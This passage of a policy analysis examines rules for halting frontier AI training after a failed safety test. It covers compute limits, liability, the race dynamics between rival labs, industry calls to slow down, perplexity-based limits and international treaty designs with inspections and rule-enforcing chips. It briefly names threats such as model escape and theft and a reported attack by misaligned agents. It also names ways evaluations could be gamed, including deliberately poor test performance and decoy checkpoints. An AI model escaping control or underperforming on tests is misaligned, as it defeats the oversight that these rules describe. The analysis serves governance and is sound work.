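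Limits on internal use address that danger. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all of their safety research. Competitors would then benefit from any capability research disguised as safety work, so an inspector wouldn't need to identify it. Under another of the group's options, companies would have to wait nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research.

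Limits on computing apply without a failed test, so companies have no incentive to game one, and they slow the use of AI to build more capable AI. But they leave a finished model that someone could steal. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, such limits raise the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because companies spend longer with each dangerous model. Slowing down or halting helps only if somebody uses the time well.

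Fist and Khan would rather redirect work than stop it. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move people and chips into safety, defence and wider use of existing models. This would preserve more of the benefits of AI than leaving chips idle. It could also work alongside a halt, since the developer of a halted run needs another use for its chips.

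Liability would leave the decision to the company but make it pay for the damage. In theory, a developer that had to pay for all the harm from a stolen model would face an expected bill of 6.7% of the damage, and would halt the run whenever the damage exceeded $22 billion. The government wouldn't need to know any of these numbers. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American common law already imposes a duty of reasonable care. SB 1047 would have spelled out that duty and let California's attorney general seek damages.

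A company can't pay more than it has. If it could pay at most $10 billion in damages, its expected bill would be about $670 million, and it would finish the run even if a theft might cost society $100 billion. A victim would also have to trace an attack to a stolen copy and show that the company had been careless. Liability is therefore useful for moderate harms but weakest for the catastrophes that a stop-if-fails rule is meant to prevent.

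Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose regulating large AI developers as entities, instead of regulating particular models or uses. For example, the law might apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of final training run costs to R&D spending, that corresponds to final training runs costing roughly $100 million.

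Their case against rules based on models is strong. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might lose a valuable training technique to a spy, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or combine two models that are harmless separately. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise continuously because one bad decision can quickly make a safe product risky, rather than to drug companies, whose products stay the same after they leave the factory.

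This approach would fix some weaknesses of a stop-if-fails rule. A covered company would have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in anything it was training, storing or using, so it couldn't avoid reporting by calling a checkpoint a new model. It might try to split itself into smaller companies to stay under $1 billion, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

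However, the Carnegie proposal does not specify what a covered company must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options ranging from simple disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants, and say the two of them may disagree about which to choose. Their proposal is therefore compatible with a stop-if-fails rule. A legislature could use spending to decide which companies to supervise, and let the supervisor halt a run when a model fails a test and the company's security or controls are too weak for what the model can do.

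## Does the rule work if rivals keep training?

A national stop-if-fails rule binds only the developers that the nation can regulate. If an American law halts a run on day 50 and a foreign rival under no such law trains a similar model to day 100, the world may get the dangerous model anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. The objection is serious, but its strength depends on how far behind the rival is and how long the halt lasts.

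### Two developers, one choice

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma, the standard term for it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both stopped.

Suppose developers A and B each have a half-trained model that has failed the same test. If only one finishes training, it gains $2 billion and the other loses $1 billion. If both finish, they gain $1 billion each. But every finished model also causes both developers an average of $1.5 billion each in damage, for example through attacks on their systems or a public backlash against the industry. These figures are invented, and the table shows the net results in billions of dollars.

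| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −2.5; B: +0.5 |
| A continues | A: +0.5; B: −2.5 | A: −2; B: −2 |

If B halts, A gains $500 million by continuing and nothing by halting. If B continues, A loses $2 billion by continuing and $2.5 billion by halting. A therefore continues in both cases, B reasons the same way, and each loses $2 billion when both could have avoided any loss by halting.

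The dilemma exists only when each model would cost each developer between $500 million and $2 billion in damage on average. Continuing brings a developer $2 billion more in business than halting, whatever the rival does, so a developer whose own model would cost it more than that should halt even if the rival continues. Below $500 million, both developers do better if both finish than if both halt, so they have no reason to restrain each other.

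If A and B are in the same country, a law can halt both, which removes the dilemma between, say, OpenAI and Anthropic. A government also counts harm to everyone in the country, while a company mostly counts the harm it would have to pay for, so a government may think halting alone is worthwhile when a company wouldn't. But governments also care about military power, which makes falling behind worse for them.

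### When one side's halt lowers the risk

Suppose developers A and B are each training a model, and each finished model has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both finish, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19% (1 − 0.9²). If A halts for good and B carries on, it is 10%. This calculation fits dangers such as theft and escape, because each extra dangerous model has to be guarded.

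The halt achieves much less if only the first model matters. The first developer to automate AI research might pull so far ahead that nobody else's model makes a difference. The risk is then 10% whether A or B builds the first model, and A's halt changes only who builds it and when. If B is more careless than A, the halt increases the risk.

Most halts would be temporary, though. Say A leads by seven months, halts for three, and uses the time to cut its model's risk to 5%. A still finishes first, and the combined risk falls from 19% to 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). But if B sees a chance to catch up and cuts corners on safety until its risk reaches about 15%, the combined risk is back at 19%.

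These examples assume that B's progress doesn't depend on A's, which is doubtful. US agencies have accused six China-based firms of extracting abilities from American models on a large scale, and a rival can't copy or steal a model that nobody has finished. So if the leader halts, its followers probably slow down somewhat too.

### How long is the lead?

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Most of the leading Chinese models in that period were open-weight, so anyone could download them, and the estimate also roughly indicates how far open-weight models lag. The estimate is nearly a year old, and the gap may have changed.

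Comparisons of released models can also understate the lead. In early December Anthropic published measurements that included three unreleased models, and the one from November scored well above its best public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese companies may also be holding models back, but outsiders can't include those models in the comparison.

Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 to 60 a year, offers another way to estimate the lag. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 25 months to match today's best model at the slow rate and about seven at the fast one. This assumes the rival learns the new methods as quickly as everyone else.

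A 30-day halt would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and a one-year halt would more than use it up. The competition objection is therefore weak against stops like those OpenAI made in 2026, none of which is known to have lasted more than about six weeks, but strong against a halt that continues until somebody solves a hard alignment problem.

### Calls to slow down together

If rivals all slowed down, none would have to give up its lead. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build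 tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter asks for tools to slow AI, but it does not call for a pause or set a threshold for using those tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later. Even this request divided the industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that Meta's chief scientist signed the letter on the same day that Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talking so much about doom.

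Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI progress should slow because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

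Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A company could therefore follow the plan without stopping a training run, as long as it took enough time over safeguards and outsiders confirmed this. The second step raises the same antitrust problem as *Coordinated Pausing*, and he acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the call came from the company that was winning. Amodei could still be right, since a leader has the most to lose by slowing down alone, but his company's lead is a good reason to let someone else set the limits.

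In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listing five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company of that, whereas its old promise, though flawed, was tied to stated thresholds.

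### A shared limit on pretraining

OpenAI's proposal comes closer to a stop-if-fails rule. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the principles that the industry should place evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Strictly, this is an approval rule, because the developer stops at the limit unless it can justify going on.

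The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave each correct next piece of text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's scores and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

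Perplexity is useful for a halting rule because the developer can calculate it continuously during pretraining and forecast it fairly well. In the hypothetical run, the developer might know before day 1 that the model would reach the limit on about day 60, and could have its safeguards ready by then. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

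Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (RL). A developer that reached the limit could stop pretraining and spend months on RL, making the model far better at hacking without changing the score that the limit uses. Developers would also need a common set of test text, and some would have a reason to make their models predict it badly.

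Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because publishing the scores makes it possible to set a limit, but without a number, no company has to do anything yet.

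### Three designs for an international rule

An agreement between states could halt training after a bad test, above a fixed amount of compute, or through the chips themselves.

| Design | What stops a run | What inspectors must see |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes judge the risk too high | The model, its test results and the developer's safeguards |
| Flat compute threshold | The run would exceed the limit | Chips, data centres and the kind of work they do |
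| Chips that enforce rules | The chips lack a valid authorisation | Chip factories, sampled chips and registries |

The first design is closest to an international stop-if-fails rule. Otto Barten, founder of the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, calls it the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A network of government safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, along with the companies that build them, and halt training if it judged the risk too high. Harmless runs could continue, but every signatory would have to trust foreign institutes' judgements or let its own institute test foreign models.

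Barnett instead builds on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, under which states would prohibit every training run above a flat threshold, whatever the model could do. They would also move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective. States would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that these aren't catastrophically dangerous. If they were, inspectors would also have to monitor the much smaller clusters that can run a finished model.

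A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. At Barnett's rates of progress, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to between about 3.3 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^24 after one year to exclude the same models. According to 凤凰网, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. A treaty that copied the 10^26 figure from California's SB 53 might miss some of the world's most capable models. Barnett's plan therefore restricts research, which is probably its most intrusive part. Inspectors might have to track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

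The third design would put the rule in the hardware. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had done and could restrict what it did next. To enforce a stop-if-fails rule, for example, it might stop a large run that lacked a recent certificate from an approved tester.

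Inspectors would then spend much of their time in factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, a resident inspector from each major bloc, and thorough tests of a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. Sampling is much better at preventing secret training than at preventing the theft of a model's weights. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 10,000, enough for a large secret training run, detection is almost certain. But extracting a model's weights may require only one compromised device, which the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including.

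Two countries that don't trust each other could each supply a security processor for the same chip, which would lock if the processors disagreed. However, such chips are years from being ready for a treaty. They also enforce a test result without making it more accurate, so a certificate from a careless tester would let a dangerous run continue.

### Why a test is harder to verify than a compute total

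Inspectors can check that a training run stayed below a compute threshold by calculating the most operations the chips could have done. If a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each do at most 10^15 operations a second, they can't do more than about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The inspectors only need to know the number of chips, their top speed and the time elapsed, so they learn nothing about the model or its data. The main way to cheat is to use chips that the inspectors don't know about.

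A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. To learn more, inspectors would need deep access to the model and permission to fine-tune it. Few governments would give that to a rival's experts, partly because a model that can attack foreign networks may well be a military secret. Inspectors would also need proof that the checkpoint they tested came from the main training run and not from a weaker model trained as a decoy.

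Even honest testers may disagree. Anthropic tried for more than nine months to settle how dangerous one of its own models was and failed, even though it had full access and every reason to find out. Barnett likewise warns that it is hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk. If an American institute judged a Chinese model too dangerous and a Chinese institute disagreed, neither could easily prove the other wrong. They could settle a dispute over the number of chips by recounting them.

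A workable treaty would probably use both compute and tests. Inspectors would choose which training runs to examine based on how much compute they use, and test results would determine which of those runs must stop. If states couldn't trust even the chip monitoring, Barnett would, as a last resort, have them switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite deep distrust.

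### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Nothing that demanding is under public discussion. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way.

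Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in their speeches at the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

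By early December neither government appeared to have promised to test models during training, limit compute or halt anything. The incident channel is still useful for a future halt, because each side could use it to explain an escape or an unexpected test result before the other assumed the worst. Barnett would like the two governments to share the locations of major data centres and information about their models' abilities next.

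Chips are the main obstacle to a joint rule. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think this will test its improved relations with China. Export controls probably lengthen the American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to halt a training run alone. But they also make China less likely to accept a joint rule, because it could suspect the rule was another way to keep it behind.

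### Could one country go first?

The United States is the obvious candidate for adopting such a rule alone. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, according to Barnett, and several of the leading developers are American. A US law could therefore halt the most advanced training runs and prevent those developers from overtaking one another during the halt. A law in a smaller country would have much less effect, because developers could train elsewhere.

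Acting first would also make a later treaty easier. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same monitoring as halting it. A country that had already inspected its own data centres could show a rival how the inspections worked and offer to let each country inspect the other's. It would also have a record of how often its tests stopped harmless runs, which nobody has yet.

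Barnett himself thinks that a country can't hold back alone for long, and that lasting restraint requires states to verify each other's compliance. A seven-month lead also leaves little time for a unilateral halt. A legislature could therefore let its regulator halt a training run for up to, say, 60 days. Any longer halt would require a new decision that considered how close foreign rivals were. Companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate this, so the government should make the estimate itself.
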